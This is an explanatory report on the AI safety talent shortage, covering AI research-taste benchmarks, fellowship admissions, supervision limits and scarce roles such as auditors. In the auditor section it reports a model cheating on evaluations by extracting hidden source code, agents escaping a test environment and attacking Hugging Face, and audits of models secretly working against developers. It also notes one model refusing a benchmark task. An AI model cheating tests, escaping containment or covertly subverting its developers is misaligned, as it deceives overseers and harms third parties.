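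In that task, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, and must select 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's average error across the nine languages. Each language counts equally, although the collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu and how strictly to filter the Mandarin, and to find experiments that can settle such questions with little compute.

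The test separates taste from coding skill by having participants, whether human or model, describe experiments in words instead of writing code. An AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment and reports back without being told whether a human or a model asked for it. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Participants see a score on practice data after each submission, but the final result depends on hidden data.

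The human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the subject. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best human attempt at each task with a model's average over six attempts. This comparison makes the test harder for the models, but with so few people on each task, the baseline represents a good expert, not necessarily the best in the field.

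The main measure is the compute multiplier. It starts from the final score of whichever did worse, the model or the expert, and compares how much computing each needed to reach that score:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed ÷ computing the model needed

If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. For models far from the expert's level or newer than the baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn estimate the multiplier partly by comparing them with other models. They also compare final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

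| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. It clearly beat the baseline, but the interval is wide, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The next three models may only have matched the baseline. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for all models and experts barely changes its result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while a human attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

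Opus 5.5 reached good solutions sooner than the experts, but its lead in final scores was much smaller, at 14% after 40 hours of computing. The efficiency matters most to organisations that are short of computing power or time, which probably includes most safety organisations outside the labs.

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. The change came with the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December, in the same quarter as Teichman's interviews. The best earlier models had a multiplier of about 0.12, meaning an expert could match their final results with about an eighth of the compute. Employers who regarded taste as a human strength were right about those models, but within a year their view was out of date, at least for this kind of task.

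### What the experts still did better

The strongest human experts began by repeating an experiment to see how much its result varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments, and Jaffe and Sherburn judge the models worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is meaningful.

AI models are also weak at prediction, one of an experienced iterator's skills. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. The models have closed about half the gap between simply guessing that each score will equal the previous one and the best accuracy possible given random variation. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. No humans took this part of the test, so it can't show whether models or humans predict better.

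Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI sort 540 of the models' solutions by how new they were, and none contained a component that was missing from the published literature. The better solutions mostly combined known methods. The human experts invented nothing either, so the result doesn't show that people are still better at invention: 20% of their solutions followed a standard recipe, 72% combined known methods, and 8% modified one. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for invention to improve the results.

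The tasks are also tidier than real research, because each has a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the researcher was not told how scoring worked. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on these versions. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four tasks. The experts also never attempted these versions, so their results might have fallen too.

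### Taste in safety research

Some safety research does produce results that can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten known faults of language models, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a way to train the fault out, tried it and checked the score. The best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. The researchers had at most eight hours each, very little time to develop a training method, so the comparison is better evidence about quick fixes than about long projects.

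Much of safety research has no such score. Nobody can yet measure how well a method would control an AI far more capable than today's, so a researcher has to judge in advance whether a project is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. They kept 92 pairs in which the researchers clearly preferred one proposal, then asked models to pick the better one.

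The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%, and random guessing would agree on 50%. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be wrong by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5's true rate may be close to 50%. Opus 5, which at least matched the experts in *TasteVal*, did no better than chance.

This is the best evidence that some research taste is still scarce, but its correct answers are whatever the researchers preferred, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for it. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its makers distinguished taste in easy-to-check research from taste in hard-to-check research, and said it was unclear how far progress on one hard-to-check benchmark would carry over to another.

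These results support half of what employers told Teichman. Connectors choose the problem, and in research that is hard to check, the models tested so far do that worse than people. But *TasteVal* measures an experienced iterator's main skill, which is choosing the next experiment on a problem somebody else has set. An iterator with "extreme research taste" may therefore stay valuable for less time than the labs hoped, except in work that can't be scored quickly.

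Employers who want taste for that kind of work will also have trouble recognising it. Baig and colleagues found that two experienced safety researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time before discussing them.

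## Why posts stay open while most applicants are rejected

AI safety organisations complain of a talent shortage while rejecting nearly everyone who applies. A shortage of supervisors explains this better than poor judgement does. Many organisations have too few people to supervise newcomers, so they reject applicants who could do good work with some help. Poor judgement may also play a part, because if experienced researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better, they probably also disagree about which of two applicants is.

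### Four meanings of "talent shortage"

People use the phrase "talent shortage" for at least four problems, and each would leave different evidence.

| What is short | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Applicants | Posts attract few applications, and programmes accept most people who apply |
| Applicants above the bar | Many people apply, but places stay empty even where there is money and a supervisor |
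| Money to pay them | Organisations can name people they would hire tomorrow if they got a grant |
| Seniors to supervise them | Organisations with money and good applicants still don't hire, but take on several juniors once a new manager arrives |

A lack of applicants doesn't explain why research posts stay open. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 fellowship and 126 received offers.

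It is harder to say whether enough applicants are above the bar. Zurek reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that they can't find enough good ones. But MATS seems to have had more good applicants than places. Its mentors thought 189 applicants worth ranking, and a third of those (63) went on a waiting list.

Money does limit small organisations, as they told yams and colleagues in 2024. But one of the study's authors thought a lack of managers held research teams back more than a lack of funding did, and MATS Research heard in late 2025 that supervision limits hiring even where the money exists.

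Job adverts fit this account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Explicitly senior titles, such as director or head of a department, made up 46% of the posts, and only 6%, or about four posts, were open to people early in their careers. The count covers every kind of job at organisations whose hiring systems are publicly readable, so it is only a rough guide to research posts. It also doesn't show whether an organisation lacks supervisors or just needs a director. The most direct test would be to check whether organisations hire several juniors soon after they gain a manager, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

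A lack of supervisors can also look like a lack of good applicants. Someone who would do good work with an hour of guidance a week meets the bar only at organisations where a senior researcher has that hour to give.

### How the supervision bottleneck works

Organisations can hire only as many juniors as their senior researchers can guide, a limit called the supervision bottleneck. Suppose a senior researcher supervises four juniors, reads their plans every week, and catches a flawed experiment before it wastes a month. With ten juniors, she would catch it only after the month was lost, if at all. So her organisation stops at four or five juniors and gives its next vacancy to someone who can choose a research question and pursue it almost alone.

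People who can do that have usually spent years in junior posts. It is sensible for each organisation to hire them rather than train juniors, but if every organisation does so, few juniors get the experience they need to become senior. The organisations then compete for the same few senior people, and hiring one from another organisation doesn't increase the total number.

Many people who could supervise would also rather not. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), people drawn to the field generally want to do their own research rather than manage other people's. The charity adds that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, so the bottleneck may be easier to relieve than the number of senior researchers suggests.

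The best evidence against the supervision bottleneck comes from MATS. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. Some of these people may not have been good mentors, however, and guiding two or three fellows for a few months is a much smaller commitment than employing them for years. Supervision therefore seems scarcer in permanent jobs than in fellowships, which would explain why fellowships have grown so much faster than the number of junior posts.

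### The arithmetic of managers and fellows

A co-author of the 2024 MATS study estimated that each manager makes room for five to ten hires. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If all of them took research jobs under new managers, the field would need 200 to 500 new managers in one year. It has only about a thousand technical safety researchers, so up to half would have to switch from research to management.

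Not every fellow wants a job straight away. Some return to a degree, do another fellowship or leave. The next calculation allows for this, but two of its numbers are assumptions.

| Step | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows finishing in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | Zurek |
| Share who seek a research job in the field that year | 50% | Assumption |
| Job-seekers | 1,000–1,250 | Calculation |
| New managers the field gains that year | 50 | Assumption |
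| Hires each manager makes room for | 5–10 | yams and colleagues |
| New posts | 250–500 | Calculation |
| Share of job-seekers who get a post | 20–50% | Calculation |

On these numbers, at least half of the job-seekers end up without a post, however good they are. Hiring them all would take 100 to 250 new managers. The last row assumes that every new post goes to a recent fellow, which overstates their chances, since experienced engineers apply for the same jobs. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out vacancies left by people who quit and any spare room under existing managers. Raising the assumed number of new managers from 50 to 100 would double the share of job-seekers who get a post.

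The calculation also shows how the bottleneck could persist. If one in five new hires is managing others three years later, the 250 to 500 hires will supply 50 to 100 new managers. At the low end, that is just enough to repeat the same amount of hiring, while at the high end the field can hire twice as many people as before. But if organisations fill the posts by recruiting each other's senior staff, they train almost no new managers.

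### Getting into a fellowship

Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Zurek's research, which was unpublished at the time. Zurek points out that this makes them more competitive than Ivy League universities.

The comparison is fair for any single programme, but it exaggerates how hard it is to get into at least one. If 1,000 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, with 30 places at each, every fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but 300 of the 1,000 people get a place. Nobody has published how many fellowships a typical applicant tries, so the real odds per person are unknown, but they must be well above 3% for anyone who applies widely.

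MATS is a little less selective, accepting 5.7% of applicants for summer 2026, and most of its rejections happened before any mentor read the application. An AI model first removed 212 people who clearly fell short. MATS then removed another 1,187 based on an AI model's scores for research skills, technical ability and soft skills. Mentors chose from the remaining 804. This use of AI may be unusual, since Zurek found that people who run these programmes are mostly very sceptical of letting AI review CVs.

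Applying widely takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant's log, records 22 hours spent on one application to MATS: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a programming test and three on a work test. MATS rejected the application. It told applicants for autumn 2026 that applying takes one to two hours, which presumably covers only the first stage. According to The Cognitive Revolution, successful applicants also need to have done some research already, so a beginner may have to produce research before getting into a programme that teaches it.

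### How many fellows stay in the field

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, but that includes independent researchers, so it is not the share who found jobs. When MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes in 2024, 78% of those who replied were doing alignment research, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. Some of the independent researchers may be people whom no organisation had room to supervise.

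Only 46% of the alumni answered that survey. The true share would be 36% if everyone who didn't answer had left the field, and 90% if they had all stayed. It is probably nearer the top of that range, because MATS's later count is also about 80%, but people with good news are more likely to answer a survey from their old fellowship.

A smaller group, the MATS fellows who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024, did worse. MATS found that 17% had not found jobs by December, while 22% were doing doctorates. Most had been aiming for a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded.

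A wider study, Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, examined 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships and also found that around 80% were working in AI safety, which surprised several readers. The profiles came from LinkedIn, where people who left the field may be less likely to list the fellowship. Some people were still on a fellowship, and a third of the profiles came from MATS. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and told a reader that the classification had involved some "eyeballing".

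Clay's more solid finding is that 11% of the fellows went on to do another fellowship. At ERA in Cambridge the figure was 20%. A second fellowship may be a sensible way to spend another three months learning, as one reader argued, but a shortage of junior posts would also lead more fellows to take one.

Other programmes probably keep less than 80% of their fellows in the field, partly because MATS is prestigious and partly because it chooses people who are nearly ready for a job. Many of those people might have entered the field without it. Zurek expects lower retention from programmes that are short or remote, or that admit people who are less committed to AI safety. Such a programme could still do more good than MATS per person who stays, because more of those people would otherwise have done something else.

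### Why a trusted reference outweighs credentials

An organisation that can supervise only a few people has to choose them carefully, because if one of a senior researcher's four juniors needs constant help, the other three get less. MATS Research found that employers therefore rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague.

An employer can't tell from a degree or a published paper how much help the candidate needed. The supervisor knows, but employers have learned to discount most supervisors' praise. One complaint was that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers can use a specific judgment from a mentor whose earlier recommendations turned out well, such as that a candidate was the third best of the 20 fellows the mentor has worked with and stopped needing weekly meetings after a month. The standard ratings that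 employers want from mentors would at least let them compare different mentors' opinions.

Connections matter in admissions. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of those who did not. Part of the gap exists because applicants with such referees also tend to have stronger applications. Mentors could also read the references when choosing, so the data don't show that the references are accurate. Once fellows had started, their mentors' ratings were only modestly related to having a referee from the field, and other parts of the application mostly accounted for this relationship.

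Fellowships are partly a way to get a reference. In a 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Most respondents were among the more engaged and successful alumni.

Employers disagree about how long they need to watch someone. Some told MATS Research that a three-month project is too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. A mentor often supplies the question and may rescue the project when it goes wrong, and a longer trial gives the mentor time to step back. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce little research.

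Both can be right, because they are looking for different things. Four weeks is enough to see whether someone can write good code and get on with a team, which may be all an employer with a long list of experiments needs to know. It is too short to see whether someone can recover from a bad research idea. Short trials also favour people who can easily take a month off work, so they would probably miss some of the experienced candidates the field most wants.

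### Other explanations for the rejections

Several criticisms of the field's hiring are well founded, but most explain who gets rejected better than why so many are. An organisation that can supervise only three newcomers might choose better ones through a fairer process, but it would not hire more.

Limits on headcount are an exception. MATS Research heard that some larger, established organisations had teams with clear capacity to grow, including senior staff with time for juniors, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. These limits could matter a great deal at the frontier labs, which employ a large share of the field, but they can't explain the shortage at a nonprofit with eight staff.

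Selection is also very noisy. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with the ratings that mentors later gave them. Across three cohorts of 55 to 67 people, the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Even those figures are probably too high, because a statistical model fitted to so few people tends to look more accurate than it is. The analysis concludes that applications can help identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the best fifth is "largely guesswork".

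Yams and colleagues had suggested using the programming test CodeSignal, for example, to compare iterators. MATS (2026) found that a randomly chosen accepted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. Among the fellows, however, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. That doesn't prove the test is useless, because a test can look useless among people it has already filtered. Height may likewise be a poor guide to which professional basketball players are best, because short people rarely make the team. But the result was the same in three cohorts, and MATS (2026) recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

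Mentors' ratings are an imperfect standard too. Mentors rate fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but the four ratings mostly rise and fall together, which may mean that each mentor is rating a general impression of the fellow. So even if there is a better way of choosing fellows, it might not show up in the ratings.

Noise in selection could explain some of the unfilled places as well as the unlucky rejections. If a fellowship has unfilled places because its selectors wrongly think nobody else is good enough, better selection would fill more of them. Zurek proposes cheap remedies, such as telling applicants who narrowly miss out that they met the standard, and letting them go straight to the interview stage at a similar programme.

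Another complaint is that organisations don't know what they need, so they write vague adverts and then reject everyone who answers. The adverts are vague about experience. Only 11 of the 69 that AIS Hiring Snapshot counted gave a minimum number of years, with a median of four. A vague advert attracts unsuitable people and may put off suitable ones. But clearer adverts for senior researchers would not create junior posts, so vagueness probably explains more of the wasted applications than of the lack of junior posts.

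The reliance on references also makes the field insular, because an employer who asks only trusted colleagues for names will mostly hear about people those colleagues already know. Zurek wrote that there are almost no pools of people outside AI safety with experience in building a field. When a reader questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find, since they share no job title and form no obvious group for an employer to approach. Another reader still found the claim astounding and pointed to the environmental movement, where the Sierra Club alone is 130 years old and has around four million members. The environmental example seems stronger than Zurek's explanation, at least for management and organising. Hiring experienced managers from other fields could relieve the supervision bottleneck directly, which fairer selection of juniors would not.

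People outside the United States and Europe face further obstacles. One of Zurek's readers objected that most fellowships and jobs are in those places, and that the few open to applicants worldwide are for technical people. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* notes that some candidates can't get a visa, live in the wrong place or can't afford to come, obstacles unrelated to their talent. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional routes overlook, but it runs mainly in Berkeley and London and accepts remote fellows only in exceptional cases. More remote places would avoid the visa problem, but remote fellows would need as much of a supervisor's time as those who attend in person.

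## The roles that are hardest to fill

AI safety organisations have more promising junior researchers than they can supervise, but they struggle to find people to audit AI companies, manage researchers, run organisations, protect secrets, deal with governments and give away money. There is less evidence about these jobs than about fellowships. Most of it comes from employers describing whom they can't find, and nobody seems to have published how long such posts stay vacant.

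### How much experience employers ask for

For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations about hiring. The leaders had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Several thought that, except in technical research, someone talented or with one to three years' experience in a relevant skill might need only a short course or a fellowship to be ready for a job.

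Hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications described more demanding requirements to BlueDot, which runs such courses. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the main difficulty was finding people who care about AI risk and can lead work independently from the start. Its example of a policy lead has worked directly with government, has a strong network there, and has turned technical research into briefings. BlueDot built this example from several employers' answers, so no single employer necessarily wanted all of that.

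The two surveys disagree less than they seem to. BlueDot's employers would accept a few impressive projects in place of a long career, and neither group insisted on years of work in AI safety itself. The surveys also covered different things, since 80,000 Hours reported what can be enough to get hired and BlueDot reported whom employers struggle to find. But the 80,000 Hours survey still suggests that, say, an official who has spent two years answering consultations in a ministry is ready to apply, while BlueDot's suggests that the official probably needs to lead something first.

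Job adverts fit BlueDot's account better, since few of the posts AIS Hiring Snapshot counted were open to early-career applicants. Neither survey includes the number of employers who gave each answer. Both organisations also wrote for job-seekers they wanted to encourage, and BlueDot ended its article by recommending its own course.

### Evaluators and auditors

An evaluator tests AI models, while an auditor checks whether a company's safety claims are true, which may involve reading internal documents and questioning staff as well as testing models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares the job to auditing in other industries, where outsiders review confidential information and publish conclusions the public can rely on.

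A good evaluator has to design difficult tests, guess how a model might get around them, and notice when it has. In June 2026, METR, an evaluation nonprofit in Berkeley, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model repeatedly cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code to find the right answers. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have overrated the model's skill and missed the cheating, which was the more worrying result.

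METR can't find enough people who can do this. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that it was short of talent, not money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR then had about 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured commitments of around $71 million, enough, before other costs, to pay about 140 people that top salary for a year.

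METR's headcount supports Barnes's account. McAleese counted 31 people there in September 2025, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person nonprofit the following spring. METR wanted to be several times larger but had barely changed in size. These figures don't show whether too few suitable people applied or METR had too few senior staff to train those who did.

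Pay may still matter, even at these salaries. METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that it can't offer shares like the labs do. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, summarised the interview. Painter thought more lab employees might join if governments set up a clear regulatory system. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited which questions the team could study, particularly about how models reason internally, and wished the field had ten times as many people.

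An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how understaffed safety work can be. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up with six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More investigators would have helped with the reading, but OpenAI would still have decided when they could visit.

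Longer audits take up a large share of the people available. In November 2026, Apollo Research agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo had about 19 staff in 2025. The six will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch this. Six METR employees, about a sixth of its staff, are getting similar long-term access at Anthropic.

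New laws could raise demand much further. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes measures in two states and in Congress, and *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) covers California. The status of these measures as of mid-November was as follows.

| Place | Stage | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
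| Illinois | Passed in July 2026 | Auditors check whether companies keep their own safety promises |
| California | Two laws signed in September 2026 | Standards for auditing organisations and a registry of evaluators |
| Massachusetts | Under negotiation in the legislature | Yearly compliance audits, and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months |
| US Congress | FRONTIER Act introduced, unlikely to pass this Congress | Auditors also judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough |

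The Massachusetts proposal would require an evaluation every four months. If it applied to five companies and each evaluation took six people the full four months, as Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will, the evaluations alone would occupy 30 people all year, nearly as many as METR employs. The true number would probably be higher, since Apollo is studying only one kind of risk and the yearly compliance audits would need people too. Even a few hundred auditors would be a small profession, but the field would have to recruit them from people the labs also want to hire.

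Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but thought the difficulty could be overcome. US Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing while private organisations grow. That would give auditors time to train, but the government would need some of the same scarce people.

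Money still constrains some of these organisations. When Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026, he had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million he wanted for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. So METR's healthy finances may not be typical.

Rules on independence would shrink the pool further. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that many of them would fail the independence standards that apply to accountants. An accountant who had dated or lived with someone at a company would normally be considered too conflicted to audit it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre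 that also hosts lab staff. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement to do the most good possible that has supplied much of the safety field's money and staff.

Gyges has a point, but acting on it would make recruitment harder. Many of the people who understand the most capable models learned about them at a lab, or alongside people who work at one. A strict rule against such ties would exclude some of the best-qualified candidates, but a lax rule would make their conclusions less credible. Training auditors who have no such ties would avoid this problem, but Irwin reports that it may take longer than many people realise.

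### Managers and operations staff

Research managers, whom MATS classes as amplifiers, keep other people's projects moving and could relieve the supervision bottleneck. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek describes them as particularly hard to find, relying mainly on interviews by MATS and BlueDot. The interviews are reasonable evidence that employers want research managers, but no one has counted the vacancies.

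Low rewards may help explain why so few people in the field want to manage others. In most companies, managing people brings higher pay and status. Zurek observes that in AI safety, running an organisation often brings more risk and responsibility than technical research, but few extra rewards. People also enter the field through programmes that select them for research, so its leaders are often researchers who may have little talent for management.

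Survey evidence is stronger for a shortage of senior operations staff, who handle hiring, budgets, contracts and whatever else an organisation needs to function. According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, employers in two surveys, one by the charity and one by a grantmaker, had most difficulty filling senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer and chief of staff. A vacancy in one of these posts can hold up everyone else. For example, an organisation with money for five researchers may not manage to employ them if nobody can run a hiring round or sort out visas.

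Zurek distinguishes "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as running a fellowship. An organisation can hire an accountant who has never heard of AI safety, but the person running a fellowship has to judge which applicants and projects are promising. For senior posts, organisations want someone both experienced and committed to reducing AI risk. Zurek heard that most candidates are either committed but junior, or senior but not especially committed.

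It is unclear how long an experienced outsider needs to learn about the field. Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs within weeks, while professional judgement takes years or decades to develop. Zurek believes fieldbuilders, who recruit and train people for AI safety, need knowledge they can't get from other fields or reading groups. Both could be right about different jobs, but if weeks are enough for a head of operations, organisations that require long involvement in AI safety are making their own shortage worse.

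Outsiders find it hard to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as operations, law and consulting, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. The group is small, and some of them may not have suited the jobs they wanted. Still, it is odd that senior professionals find it so hard to join when people in the field complain of having too few of them.

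Few programmes train people for non-research work in AI safety. In April 2026 the organisations Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists. They estimated that about seven fellowships would train around 300 people for non-research work that year, while 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships. The field may need fewer generalists than researchers, so this difference doesn't prove there is a shortage of generalists.

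They had heard that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer meet the core requirements. This is anecdotal, and it comes from people promoting a programme to solve the problem, but it matches the surveys. It suggests that more advertising would help little, and that organisations would do better to train some of the people who already apply.

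### Information security and policy

Information security staff protect an organisation's systems from intruders. At a frontier lab, they might try to stop a spy from copying a model's files, or limit which employees can access them. Zurek reports that respondents to a 2023 survey of the field's needs often mentioned security experts, and that few programmes train people for AI security.

The best numbers come from *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, which analysed the AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours listed on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Nearly half of the frontier-lab jobs listed required security skills, according to Zurek. This figure measures demand rather than difficulty in hiring, since a lab may fill a security job within a week. 80,000 Hours also chooses which jobs to list and deliberately includes security, so the share among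 all the labs' vacancies must be much lower.

Demand may also change soon because AI models are getting better at security work. Zurek wanted someone to forecast how models such as Anthropic's Mythos would affect these jobs. The models might do some of the work, or they might help attackers so much that labs need more defenders.

Policy staff turn concerns about AI into rules that a government could adopt and enforce. Someone working on an audit law, for example, has to know what auditors can test, which committee will consider the bill, and whose support it needs. Zurek cites unpublished evidence of a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. Few people have had a chance to gain both technical knowledge and political experience, since a machine-learning engineer may never have met a legislator and an experienced legislative aide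 may not know how a model can cheat on a test.

Practical requirements reduce the number of candidates further. Work on American policy usually means living in Washington or visiting often, and work on EU policy usually means the same for Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. This may be why the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey found European citizens with knowledge of AI so hard to recruit. The leaders thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty, and that it could include legal work, contributing to public consultations or building relationships with officials.

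About 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance and policy, and Zurek guesses that several hundred people finish them each year. Most had plenty of applicants, but at least a few left places unfilled, as in research. Zurek is less certain about policy than about any other part of the field, partly because the most thorough public account of policy hiring dates from 2023. Several states have written AI safety laws since then, so the need for people who can draft and negotiate them has probably grown.

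### Grantmakers

Grantmakers decide which AI safety projects a foundation should fund. They read applications, and also look for gaps, design projects to fill them, and search for someone to run each one. Zurek's figure of 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide comes from *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks these grantmakers direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year and expects the total to exceed $1 billion soon.

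80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, and says it might soon receive that much every year. If 50 grantmakers give out $500 million a year, each has to give out $10 million on average. At $5 billion a year, each would have to give out $100 million. They could make bigger grants, but small and unusual projects would then probably get even less attention.

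Coefficient Giving had so few job applicants in May 2026 that it extended the deadline, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Even so, the number of grantmakers can grow quickly. Zurek reports that the foundation's technical safety team tripled in a year, and that Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten. Most claims of a shortage come from grantmakers, who know how many promising projects they neglect but also want people to apply to work with them.

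Sources disagree about how senior a grantmaker should be. 80,000 Hours has suggested that people often need to become experts in a field before they can fund it well. But Hazell joined Coefficient Giving straight from graduate school, and Jake Mendel, who works there, says even junior grantmakers can help develop its strategy for technical safety.

Critics complain that those who fund policy work have little experience of political advocacy. A grantmaker who spoke to Zurek replied that advocates learn less from experience than people assume, because they can rarely tell which of their efforts changed a policy. The grantmaker also thought it was usually better to hire someone young and committed and let them learn than to hire an experienced outsider. Zurek notes that this grantmaker had also started young. The argument about feedback is good, but it applies equally to grantmakers, who are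 even further from the results, and an experienced advocate would at least know how a legislature works.

### Founders and leaders

Founders and heads of organisations are the least documented group. Employers and grantmakers often say that they are scarce, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* lists the supply of founders as another limit on what Coefficient Giving can do. It proposes that grantmakers spend more time looking for founders, especially outside the people they already know. Zurek found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders and guessed that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year. Some founders come from research programmes. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded an AI safety organisation.

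A shortage of leaders could be hard to see. If a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of a sense of duty. The organisation then has no vacancy, but it has lost a good researcher to a management job they didn't want. A shortage of founders is even harder to see from job adverts, because founders usually create their own posts.

Incubators, which help people start organisations, would be the best source of evidence. The field needs more founders if incubators can't fill their places, and more money and support for founders if incubators turn good ones away. Zurek knew of no incubator that had published evidence of a shortage.

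## What it means for safety research to accelerate AI

Filling the field's vacant posts would produce more safety research, but it might also bring more capable AI sooner. This is more serious if the effect is large, but people who argue about its size often mean different things by "acceleration".

### Capabilities externalities
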